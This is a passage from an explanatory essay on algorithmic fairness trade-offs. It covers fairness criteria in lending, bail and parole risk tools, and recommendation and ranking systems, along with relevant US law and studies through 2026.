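gap = ½ × |(FPR₁ − FPR₂) − (FNR₁ − FNR₂)|,

where 1 and 2 stand for the two groups. A gap of 0.2 is therefore an average difference of 20 percentage points. By the same formula, the gap between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data was about 0.21. Anyone who thinks ProPublica found a serious disparity in Broward County should hesitate to call 0.2 a small one.

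The formula can also miss unfairness completely. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of good borrowers and approves 30% of defaulters in one group, while both rates are 10% in the other. Both error rates are three times as high in the first group, but the differences cancel and the gap is zero. In effect, the formula measures whether the lender is more lenient to one group than to the other. That probably explains much of its 0.95 correlation with demographic parity. Kozodoi and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the two criteria are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory.

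A bank might not match the 4.9% figure either, because the best combinations were identified from their results on the test data, and a bank has to choose its model before it knows how new customers will behave. I still expect the general pattern to hold, which is that reducing a large gap costs much less per point than removing the last of it. That is a good reason to have a tolerance, but it does not establish how large the tolerance should be.

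### When more lending hurts the borrower

Profit figures do not show whether borrowers gain. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines this by modeling how each lending rule changes a disadvantaged group's average credit score. In the model, a borrower's score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default.

As in the earlier example, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default, so a loan changes their expected score by 75 − 225*r* points, where *r* is the risk of default. Suppose a group of 100 applicants has 20 at 10% risk, 20 at 20%, 20 at 40% and 40 at 60%. The lender approves the safest first.

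| Share of the group approved | Highest risk approved | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 20% | +16.5 |
| 60% | 40% | +13.5 |
| 80% | 60% | +1.5 |
| 90% | 60% | −4.5 |

A lender that breaks even at 18% would approve only the group's safest 20 people. Raising the approval rate to 40% or 60% helps the group. At 80% the group still gains, but less than it would have without a constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 90% the group's average score falls, which they call active harm. Demographic parity would therefore harm the group it is meant to protect if the lender approves 90% of a better-off group and has to match that rate.

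Equal opportunity can also do harm. Suppose 90 people in the better-off group have a 5% risk and ten have a 40% risk. A lender that approves only the 90 reaches about 93% of the group's good borrowers. To approve the same share of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group, it would again have to lend to about 90 people. Liu and colleagues show that either criterion can help or harm, depending on how much it increases lending. In their model, a lender that only maximises profit does no active harm as long as it stops lending before borrowers start to lose on average.

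The result depends heavily on treating the credit score as the borrower's welfare. Under the values Gupta and colleagues assign to borrowers, a loan is better than a refusal up to a default risk of about 69%, so every loan in the table helps the person who gets it. The dispute over parity is therefore partly about how bad default is. A missed payment on a small personal loan and a repossessed house may call for different answers, even at the same default risk.

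The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on errors in the lender's risk estimates. If a lender overestimates a group's risk, it approves fewer of the group's members than it should by its own standard, so pressure to approve more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues find that such overestimates widen the range of cases in which fairness constraints help. If the lender underestimates the group's risk, the same pressure is more dangerous.

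### An audit of loan prices

At least one real lender seems to have made both mistakes, for different groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. Its main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every monthly repayment and all the information the platform used to assess risk.

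They compared how profitable the loans were for each group. If interest rates accurately reflect risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged its members too much for their risk. Default rates would be a weaker test because a group with more high-risk borrowers will default more often even when the lender prices every loan correctly, a problem known as infra-marginality.

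| Borrowers | Annual return on their loans |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, the platform gave Black borrowers and men favourable prices and charged women too much. Coots and colleagues considered several explanations. Lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, but that should have produced the opposite gaps here, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. The researchers also checked whether these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The pattern remained when they estimated returns as if everyone approved had taken the first loan they asked for.

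The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform would not share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same inputs, which excluded race and gender. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Among people the platform charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's own scores had similar errors.

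Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors but hardly improved overall prediction. A standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 to 0.667. Even so, approval rates would have fallen by three percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 points, adding about $140 over the life of a $10,000 loan at around 15%.

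The same group can therefore look favoured or disfavoured depending on the criterion. In the 2003 data, a race-blind cut-off refused good Black borrowers more often than other good borrowers, which is unfair by the standard of equal opportunity. In the 2019 data, Black borrowers paid less under race-blind pricing than their risk warranted, which a defender of calibration would call unfair to everyone else. These findings are compatible. Together they reproduce the COMPAS dispute with lower stakes, and knowing the stakes does not settle which criterion a lender should use.

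The audit covers only one platform and examines prices, not refusals. Returns would have looked equal even if the platform had turned away creditworthy minority applicants at random, as long as it treated the rest fairly. The platform also had to infer race and gender from names and other data, because American lenders generally may not ask for them outside mortgages. These guesses may hide part of a disparity, so the true gaps could be larger.

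### What American law leaves open

An American lender could not legally adopt most of the rules that Hardt and colleagues compared. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid disparate treatment, which includes basing a credit decision on race or sex. That rules out separate cut-offs by race, whether the aim is equal opportunity, equalized odds or maximum profit, as well as the simplest correction for the prices women paid on the platform.

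Courts have also applied both statutes to disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others without good reason. As Coots and colleagues describe the test, the person suing must identify a specific practice that causes a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need, and in lending cases courts have accepted only the need to judge creditworthiness. A lender cannot justify charging one group more because its members were willing to pay more. Even if the lender shows a legitimate need, it can lose if a less discriminatory practice would have achieved the same goal.

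That last step gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Two models can predict default about equally well and still approve different people, because they rely on different parts of an applicant's record. Suppose one approves 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants, while another, equally accurate, approves 79% and 68%. A lender that trains many models can find the second one and apply it to everyone with a single cut-off. The lender needs data on race, or estimates of it, to compare the models but not to decide on applications.

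This limits the available methods. Reweighing uses group membership only to prepare the training data, while the reject option uses it to change individual decisions. The legal search also has a different target from the one most researchers recommend. Auditors commonly compare approval rates or interest rates between groups, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal error rates. Coots and colleagues point out that such a gap may only reflect differences in creditworthiness.

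Federal support for the search has largely disappeared in 2026. On April 22, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

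The CFPB rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, through which lenders could offer credit designed for disadvantaged groups. These programs were an important exception to the ban on considering race, so the rule narrows both lenders' duty to avoid unequal results and their legal freedom to treat groups differently.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Two of those plaintiffs are companies with a commercial interest in the subject. BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders, and SolasAI develops software. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second lawsuit in October, as Rouzer (2026)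 reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. As far as news coverage through November shows, there has been no ruling in either case and the rule remains in force.

Mortgages differ from personal loans because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the CFPB rule does not amend that act. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

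New Jersey has gone further, adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says the rule makes lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas federal law makes the person suing prove that one did. It also argues that the safest way for a lender to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

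That objection is strongest against separate cut-offs for each race. It is weaker against a search among race-blind models, since any of them will treat two applicants with the same record alike. But the lender would still be choosing a model partly because of its effect on racial groups, and the association could object to that too.

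## What equal error rates cost in bail and parole

A fairness constraint reduces a lender's profit, but it may lead a court to jail harmless people it would otherwise have released and to fail to prevent some violent crimes. These harms are hard to measure because courts record arrests instead of crimes, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free.

### The price in Broward County

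The best-known estimate comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who tested their argument for a single threshold on 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They estimated each defendant's risk of being arrested for a violent crime within two years, using a model that did not include race. Every rule they compared detained 30% of the defendants, about the share whom COMPAS scored as medium or high risk, so they could measure the harm from a fairness constraint as extra crime.

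Under the single threshold, the simulated court detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent arrest in the two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing gaps like these made other outcomes worse.

| What the rule equalises | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
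|---|---|---|
| Detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of every 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300. With equal false positive rates, about 42 of those 300 are people the court would have released under a single threshold, and it releases 42 riskier people in their place. Since the number of detainees stays the same, each extra violent reoffender the court releases means one more harmless person in jail. The constraint lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants but increases the total number of harmless people detained.

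The real increase in violent crime could be smaller than 7%. The simulation treats detention as preventing every violent crime in the next two years, but people held before trial usually spend days or months in jail and could still commit some of those crimes after their release. The 7% estimate also assumes that the court makes error rates exactly equal. The first people a court swaps have risks just above and just below the cut-off, so closing the first few points of the gap adds very little violent crime. A court that allowed a five-point gap would see an increase of less than 7%, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not estimate how much less.

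### When arrests are a poor measure of crime

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object to how researchers measure this cost. A court wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but the data show only who is arrested. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a tool that predicts arrests will overstate the danger they pose. A constraint that lowers their scores could then make the tool worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

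The logic is sound, but it depends on facts that can't be learned from arrest data. Suppose 12% of group A and 6% of group B are rearrested. Perhaps 20% of each group reoffends, and the police catch 60% of offenders in group A but only 30% in group B. The groups are then equally dangerous, and flagging them at the same rate doesn't reduce public safety. But the arrest rates would be the same if 20% of group A and 10% of group B reoffended and the police caught 60% of offenders in both. In that case, equal flag rates would mean releasing some people from group A while detaining safer people from group B.

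The evidence of bias in arrests is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. The evidence is more disputed for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) accepts that the two roughly match, but shows that the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varies with features of the offence, including the offender's race.

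The objection is therefore more damaging to a tool that predicts any new arrest than to the 7% estimate, which counts only arrests for violent crimes. But biased policing can still raise a Black defendant's score for violent crime, because past arrests also go into the score. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) notes that all the risk tools it examines use arrest history as an input.

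### What the error counts show

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained models on COMPAS data, with and without fairness constraints. They report that demographic parity reduced accuracy by a relative 31% for Black people (from 76.0% to 52.5%) and 4.5% for everyone else (from 81.9% to 78.2%). These figures seem to measure how often the models agreed with COMPAS's own high and low labels, since the dataset does not record new arrests.

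A second dataset does include new arrests, but its error counts are easy to misread because the article first defines "positive" as high risk, then uses it for low risk in its results and conclusion. Only the second meaning fits the numbers, since about 65% of the people counted are "positive", close to the share who were not rearrested in Barenstein's corrected data. In plain words, the counts for demographic parity are as follows.

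| | Black people, standard model | Black people, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no new arrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Passed as safe, new arrest | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Passed as safe, no new arrest | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |
| **All flags** | **218 of 621** | **14 of 621** | **82 of 623** | **9 of 623** |

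The parity model nearly equalized error rates by flagging almost nobody. It flagged 20 of the 441 people who had a new arrest, while the standard model flagged 210. The parity model's predictions were right about 66% of the time, and flagging nobody would have been right 65% of the time.

Bias in arrests cannot justify this result. If the police arrest Black people too readily, that is a reason to lower Black people's scores relative to everyone else's, not to stop flagging nearly everyone else as well. There are also more misses than recorded, because some people who were rated safe and had no new arrest will have offended without being caught.

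The results for equalized odds are more favourable to the article's conclusion. Compared with its own standard model, the constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who had a new arrest. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Anyone who thinks wrongly flagging a person is somewhat worse than missing a rearrest would prefer the constrained model.

However, that model did not equalise the error rates, at least when measured against new arrests.

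| | Black people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, standard model | 27% | 10% |
| False positive rate, constrained model | 8% | 3% |
| False negative rate, standard model | 24% | 50% |
| False negative rate, constrained model | 51% | 72% |

A harmless Black person was still almost three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person who was not Black. The constrained model also issued about half as many flags, so most of the change could have come from leniency towards everyone. A better test would hold the number of flags constant, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did with detentions.

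Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that Black people receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and take the gap as a sign of how biased the arrest data are. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their table of variables contains no count of prior offences, so part of the gap may reflect differences in criminal record. Their evidence is good reason to doubt any precise figure for the cost of fairness in this field, but it does not show that the cost is zero.

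### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a court can often equalise error rates without giving up calibration. The earlier impossibility results apply when one output, either a score or a flag, must satisfy both kinds of criterion. Reich and Vijaykumar instead require calibrated scores, and equal error rates in the flags a court produces by applying one cut-off to those scores.

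In the first section's example, the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If both groups have a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 40%, then 71% of flagged people in group A reoffend, as do 35% of those who pass. In group B, 38% of flagged people and 12% of those who pass reoffend. A court could use these percentages as the scores, giving each person the reoffending rate for their group and flag status. These scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 36% flags the same people, so it satisfies equalized odds.

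This works only if, in every group, people who pass reoffend at a rate below the cut-off and people who are flagged reoffend at a rate at or above it. The example fails at a cut-off of 30%, because people who pass in group A are too risky to release by the court's standard. Better data make these conditions easier to meet.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version to 6,150 Broward County defendants. They kept ProPublica's cutoff between low and higher scores, which corresponds to a 46% risk of reoffending, and treated missing a reoffender as 1.17 times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. Their method removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

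Reich and Vijaykumar's method does not remove the harm to public safety. It starts from the best available risk estimates and changes some people's scores at random, with different probabilities for each race. Two defendants with the same estimated risk can therefore end up on opposite sides of the threshold because of their race. The court applies one threshold to the altered scores, but a comparison with the original estimates would show that it treats defendants of different races differently. A judge who saw a defendant's full record would also have reason to ignore the altered score. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equalizing error rates still means giving up some accuracy, and that a flag still implies a different level of risk in different groups.

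### Programmes where equality cost almost nothing

In some public programmes the loss seems to be tiny. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that allocate scarce help: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and advice for American teachers raising money for their classrooms. The outreach programme could contact 500 people in four months. Without an adjustment, the share of people reached among those who would return to jail was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people.

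Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme reached the same share of people in need in every group. They fixed the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data. In all four settings, the share of selected cases that needed help changed by less than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity partly explains why the losses they found were small. A programme with few places selects only people at high risk, and many people just above and just below the cut-off need help. If a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who have a 42% risk with 50 who have a 38% risk, it loses two correct selections, which lowers the share of correct selections by 0.4 percentage points. They expect larger losses where a programme has more places, or where a model predicts much less well for one group. Both conditions could apply to bail,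 where the Broward County simulation detained 30% of defendants.

The finding may still be closer to the 7% estimate than it appears. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of them commit a violent crime. A 7% increase means about five more violent reoffenders, so the share of the 300 detainees who would have reoffended falls by 1.6 percentage points. The loss looks small when reported this way. The mistakes differ, however, in the harm they do. A missed outreach visit may do lasting damage, but few people would consider it as harmful as a violent assault.

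### Nobody sees what detained people would have done

All these estimates depend on knowing who would have reoffended. In bail, that information is missing for the people a false positive hurts most, because they were detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate this selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which of the outcomes a risk tool is supposed to predict can be observed.

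Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and of the 700 it releases, 70 commit a new offence and 630 prove harmless. The false positive rate is zero if all 300 detainees would have offended, and 32% (300 out of 930) if none would have. The court's records are compatible with any rate in that range. If another court detains only 50 people and 850 of those it releases prove harmless, its false positive rate cannot exceed 6%. The more people a court detains, the less it can know about its false positives, so the rate is most uncertain for the group it detains most often.

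High stakes also make it harder to test predictions by acting against some of them. A film service can show viewers some films it expects them to dislike and see whether it was right. A lender can approve a random sample of risky applicants and accept some losses. A court that released high-risk defendants at random to check its predictions would put the public at risk.

Researchers often estimate how detained people would have behaved if released by looking at released people with similar records. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) explains why this can mislead. If a judge detains someone because of a threat to a witness that never entered the data, that person is more dangerous than released people whose records look the same.

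Differences between judges offer a better method. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that rely on nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70% of a similar group, researchers can use the first judge's additional releases to learn how some of the people detained by the second would have behaved. They can't learn this way about people whom both judges would detain. Some methods assume that anyone rejected by several decision-makers would have had a bad outcome. In bail, this assumption would count people wrongly detained by several judges as correctly detained.

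When no such comparison is available, an analyst can report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that missing outcomes create uncertainty about both a tool's error rates and the best combination of accuracy and fairness that any tool could achieve. An analyst should make the same assumption about detainees when calculating both. Otherwise a tool might look wasteful only because the two calculations used different assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) raises a related difficulty for automated systems, which must learn from cases with no known right answer.

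The Broward County estimate also has this problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept only defendants who either had a violent arrest within two years or spent at least two years free without one. This excluded people who had no violent arrest but spent much of the period in jail, so the sample probably makes defendants look more dangerous than they were.

A perfect forecast of what defendants would do if released would still leave part of the cost unknown. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a court also needs to know what defendants would do under the alternative. In most American courts, that alternative is cash bail, which many defendants pay.

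| Type of defendant | New arrest if released without cash bail | New arrest if the court sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no |
| Preventable | yes | no |
| Hopeless | yes | yes |
| Backlash | no | yes |

An ordinary error rate counts cash bail as correct for both the second and third types, although bail prevents an arrest only for the second. A fairness constraint therefore reduces safety if it releases people of the second type but not if it releases mainly people of the third, and a risk score cannot distinguish the two types.

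### What happens when judges use the scores

In most courts a tool advises the judge who decides, so equalising the tool's errors may not equalise the errors that defendants experience. Randomised trials show how much the two can differ. Two of these trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex.

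In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the assessment to the judge in a random selection of first hearings. The judge could follow, change or ignore its recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the assessment and still in 25% with it. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

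The random assignment also avoids part of the selective labels problem. The two sets of cases should contain about the same share of harmless people. If the judge releases ten more harmless people in one set, ten fewer harmless people in that set face cash bail, even though nobody knows the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the judge's errors with and without the tool, and they found no significant improvement with it. Following the tool alone would have produced more errors, especially false positives, than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent offences.

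In Utah, by contrast, judges were harsher than the tool. Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. When the tool recommended release, judges who did not see the recommendation set cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who saw it. The tool made these judges more lenient, but they still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

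Other field evidence is mixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a Virginia trial in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were almost twice as likely to be released as defendants at other agencies, and those released were less risky on average. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Stevenson's finding that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose in Kentucky after a law made risk assessment mandatory.

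They also describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges relied on a risk tool less over time. Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. They also gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those they gave older defendants at the same risk. A score that met every fairness criterion would not have prevented either difference.

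The evidence on parole is thinner. Philadelphia's probation and parole department ran a randomised trial of a tool that helped it decide how closely to supervise people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that the tool reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending. Because the trial concerned supervision in the community, it provides little evidence about how many prisoners a board could safely release. None of the bail or parole trials tested a tool designed to have equal error rates, so estimates of what is lost by requiring them still rely on simulations.

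### The constitutional limit

A court willing to accept the drawbacks of equalizing error rates might still be legally barred from doing so. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts how American states may classify people by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect separate risk cut-offs for each race to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of judicial review. The state would have to show that it had a compelling reason to use race and had used it no more than necessary. In 2023, the Supreme Court applied that standard when it rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

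American law restricts the usual method of equalising error rates most when the state makes the decision. This is a problem for the view that high stakes call for equal error rates, because the state decides bail and parole, where Ruf and colleagues insist on them. The Equal Protection Clause does not bind a private film service, which could equalise its error rates but has much less reason to.

Hellman sees more room for using race in designing a tool than in setting cut-offs. Suppose stable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A designer could use data on race to discover this and then decide which factors the tool should include. Hellman argues that this need not count as treating people differently because of race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai build on this argument. They would require companies that supply tools to courts to make reasonable efforts to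 apply fairness constraints, and they argue that correcting a bias that the model itself adds is not affirmative action.

A constraint applied only during training is probably easier to defend than separate cut-offs. But Wilms and Heitz found that a model that is never given race can still approximate separate cut-offs by using other traits, and opponents could argue that this was the purpose. Reich and Vijaykumar's method looks harder to defend, because it uses each defendant's group to decide how to alter the score.

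Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one threshold. Better data would reduce errors. A higher threshold for everyone would keep more harmless people in every group out of jail, but courts would also release more people who go on to offend. Courts could also replace jail with supervision in the community for some risky defendants. False positive rates might remain unequal, but each false positive would do less harm. The public would bear any extra crime that supervision failed to prevent.

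## Whether recommendation errors are low-stakes

Ruf and colleagues use film recommendation as an example of a system that may give up equal error rates for more utility. This is good advice only if the errors do little harm and tolerating unequal error rates brings a real gain. Few studies have measured the gain, and the harm depends heavily on what the system recommends.

### Who bears the errors

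A recommender predicts what a person will want and shows the most promising items first. It can err by showing a viewer something dull or by leaving out something the viewer would have loved. The viewer notices only the dull suggestion, and can skip it.

Recommendation errors can also harm the people and businesses being recommended. A shop, musician or job candidate ranked too low may lose a sale, a listener or an interview. Good suggestions to viewers do not make up for these losses.

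A recommendation can also do harm when the prediction is right. If a feed correctly predicts that a 13-year-old will keep watching, its operator may count that as a success. Comparing error rates between groups would not detect this kind of harm. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed and addicted children. Meta denies the allegations and any liability (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026), so the settlement does not prove the harm, but it does make it hard to assume that feeds are low-stakes.

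### Applying the criteria to a ranked list

Fairness criteria for classifiers compare how often each group gets a favourable decision. A ranked list gives everyone a place, and some places are much better than others. Suppose a search returns ten equally qualified candidates, with five men ranked above five women. All ten appear, so demographic parity and equal opportunity both seem to hold.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of ranking quality, divides each result's value by the logarithm of one plus its position, so third place counts half as much as first. If recruiters' attention falls off in the same way, the five men get 65% of it. Alternating men and women, starting with a man, still gives the men about 55%. To remove the rest of the gap, the system would have to vary who comes first from one search to the next.

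*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn dealt with position by requiring fair representation at every point in the list. LinkedIn sets a target share for each group, and the top *k* results must include at least that share of *k*, rounded down. If the target for women is 40%, the first five results must include at least two women, the first ten at least four and the first 25 at least ten. With a target of 50%, the rule forbids the list with five men at the top but allows the alternating one.

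The ranking approximates a version of demographic parity if its target is based on all candidates, and a version of equal opportunity if the target is based on candidates who match the recruiter's search, assuming that matching the search counts as being qualified. LinkedIn chose equal opportunity, so its method cannot correct a search that excludes good candidates. For example, a search that requires ten unbroken years of experience would exclude people who took time off to raise children.

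### What relaxing fairness gains

LinkedIn tested the method in 2018 on Recruiter, its tool for finding job candidates. For three weeks, a random half of several hundred thousand users saw the adjusted rankings, and the rest saw the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary ranking | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average share of its target that the less represented gender reached in the top 100 | about 77% | about 99% |
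| Messages recruiters sent | | no significant change (within 1%) |
| Messages that got a positive reply | | no significant change (within 1%) |

LinkedIn then introduced the adjusted ranking for every Recruiter user. The number of messages sent is a weak test, because a recruiter who wants to contact 30 people will probably contact 30 regardless of who appears in the results. Positive replies are more informative, since poorly matched candidates should be less interested. But neither figure shows whether the women who moved up the list received more messages or got jobs.

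The loss was probably small because many candidates just inside and just outside the top 100 will be almost equally promising, which is the reason Rodolfa and colleagues gave for public programmes. This weakens the case for relaxing fairness when stakes are low, because giving up equality has almost no benefit when the loss from keeping it is so small, even if the decisions are trivial. Candidate search is not trivial anyway, since it affects who gets a job.

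More recent experiments with online marketplaces found a clearer trade-off. *Equity by Design?* (2026) imposes fairness constraints meant to benefit sellers in three datasets, including one of Amazon reviews, and examines the effect on buyers. Researchers had seen cases in which such constraints did not make buyers worse off. This "free fairness" disappeared under more realistic conditions, although the paper describes the remaining trade-off as "real, but not zero-sum". The best balance differed between datasets, so a platform cannot simply copy the balance another uses. The long-term effect on a working marketplace has not been measured.

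Many studies of bias in recommender systems measure performance or fairness but not both, so they cannot reveal a trade-off between the two. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews attempts to reduce bias in recommenders that learn from users' reactions to earlier suggestions. It found that 54% of the studies measured only performance, 17% measured only fairness and 29% measured both. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to use performance measures. A platform that relaxes fairness to gain utility may therefore have little idea how much fairness it is giving up or how much utility it gains in return.

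### Facebook's choice of a baseline

Facebook considered equal error rates for its own systems and rejected them as a baseline, for reasons that had little to do with low stakes. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach of a Facebook team that included Corbett-Davies. The team treats a product's goals and the content of its rules as value judgements, and uses statistics to check whether people and models apply those rules in the same way to every group.

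The team's examples are filters for spam and bullying. A false positive removes a harmless post and mainly hurts its author, while a false negative leaves a bad post in other people's feeds. Suppose the company decides that wrongly removing a post is ten times as bad as missing a spam post. By Elkan's formula, the filter should remove a post only if its probability of being spam is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

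If an error does the same harm whichever group it affects, the same cut-off should apply to everyone. To check whether it does, the team uses posts that scored close to the cut-off to estimate what share of posts exactly at the cut-off break the rules. Bakalar and colleagues call this share the prevalence at the threshold. If it is 91% for group A but 80% for group B, the filter removes group B's posts on weaker evidence. This amounts to counting a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a miss for group A, but only four times as bad for group B.

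Human moderators give a yes or no instead of a score, so the team estimates the threshold from the moderators' mistakes on posts that an expert has also judged.

Error rates have two drawbacks here. One is infra-marginality. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if the filter is harsh on its arguments. The other is that users can manipulate the rates. Suppose members of one group post 100 subtle insults and the filter misses 50, giving the group the same 50% false negative rate as other groups. They then post another 100 insults so crude that the filter catches them all. The group's false negative rate drops to 25%, and the filter would have to let all 100 subtle insults through to bring it back to 50%.

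Facebook's practice is therefore compatible with Ruf and colleagues' advice, but it is based on the argument for a single threshold, which could apply equally well to a court.

The measure requires accurate labels and information about group membership, but platforms rarely collect users' race or religion. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that there are no best practices yet for measuring fairness in more complex systems, which would include most ranked feeds.

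### The housing-advertising case against Meta

The feed that carries birthday greetings also carries advertisements for homes, jobs and loans. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta decides which members of that audience see the ad. It holds an automatic auction each time it has space to fill, and gives each competing ad a value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality.

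If the model predicts that Black users are less likely to click on an ad for a house, fewer of them may see it, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Someone who never sees the ad may not know the house was available, and so wouldn't know to complain.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta let advertisers choose audiences using race, sex and other protected traits. It also alleged that Meta relied on such traits both in a tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing audience and in the system that decides who sees each ad. The parties settled at once. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to stop using the similar-audience tool for housing ads and to build a new ad delivery system.

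Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. For each ad it calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

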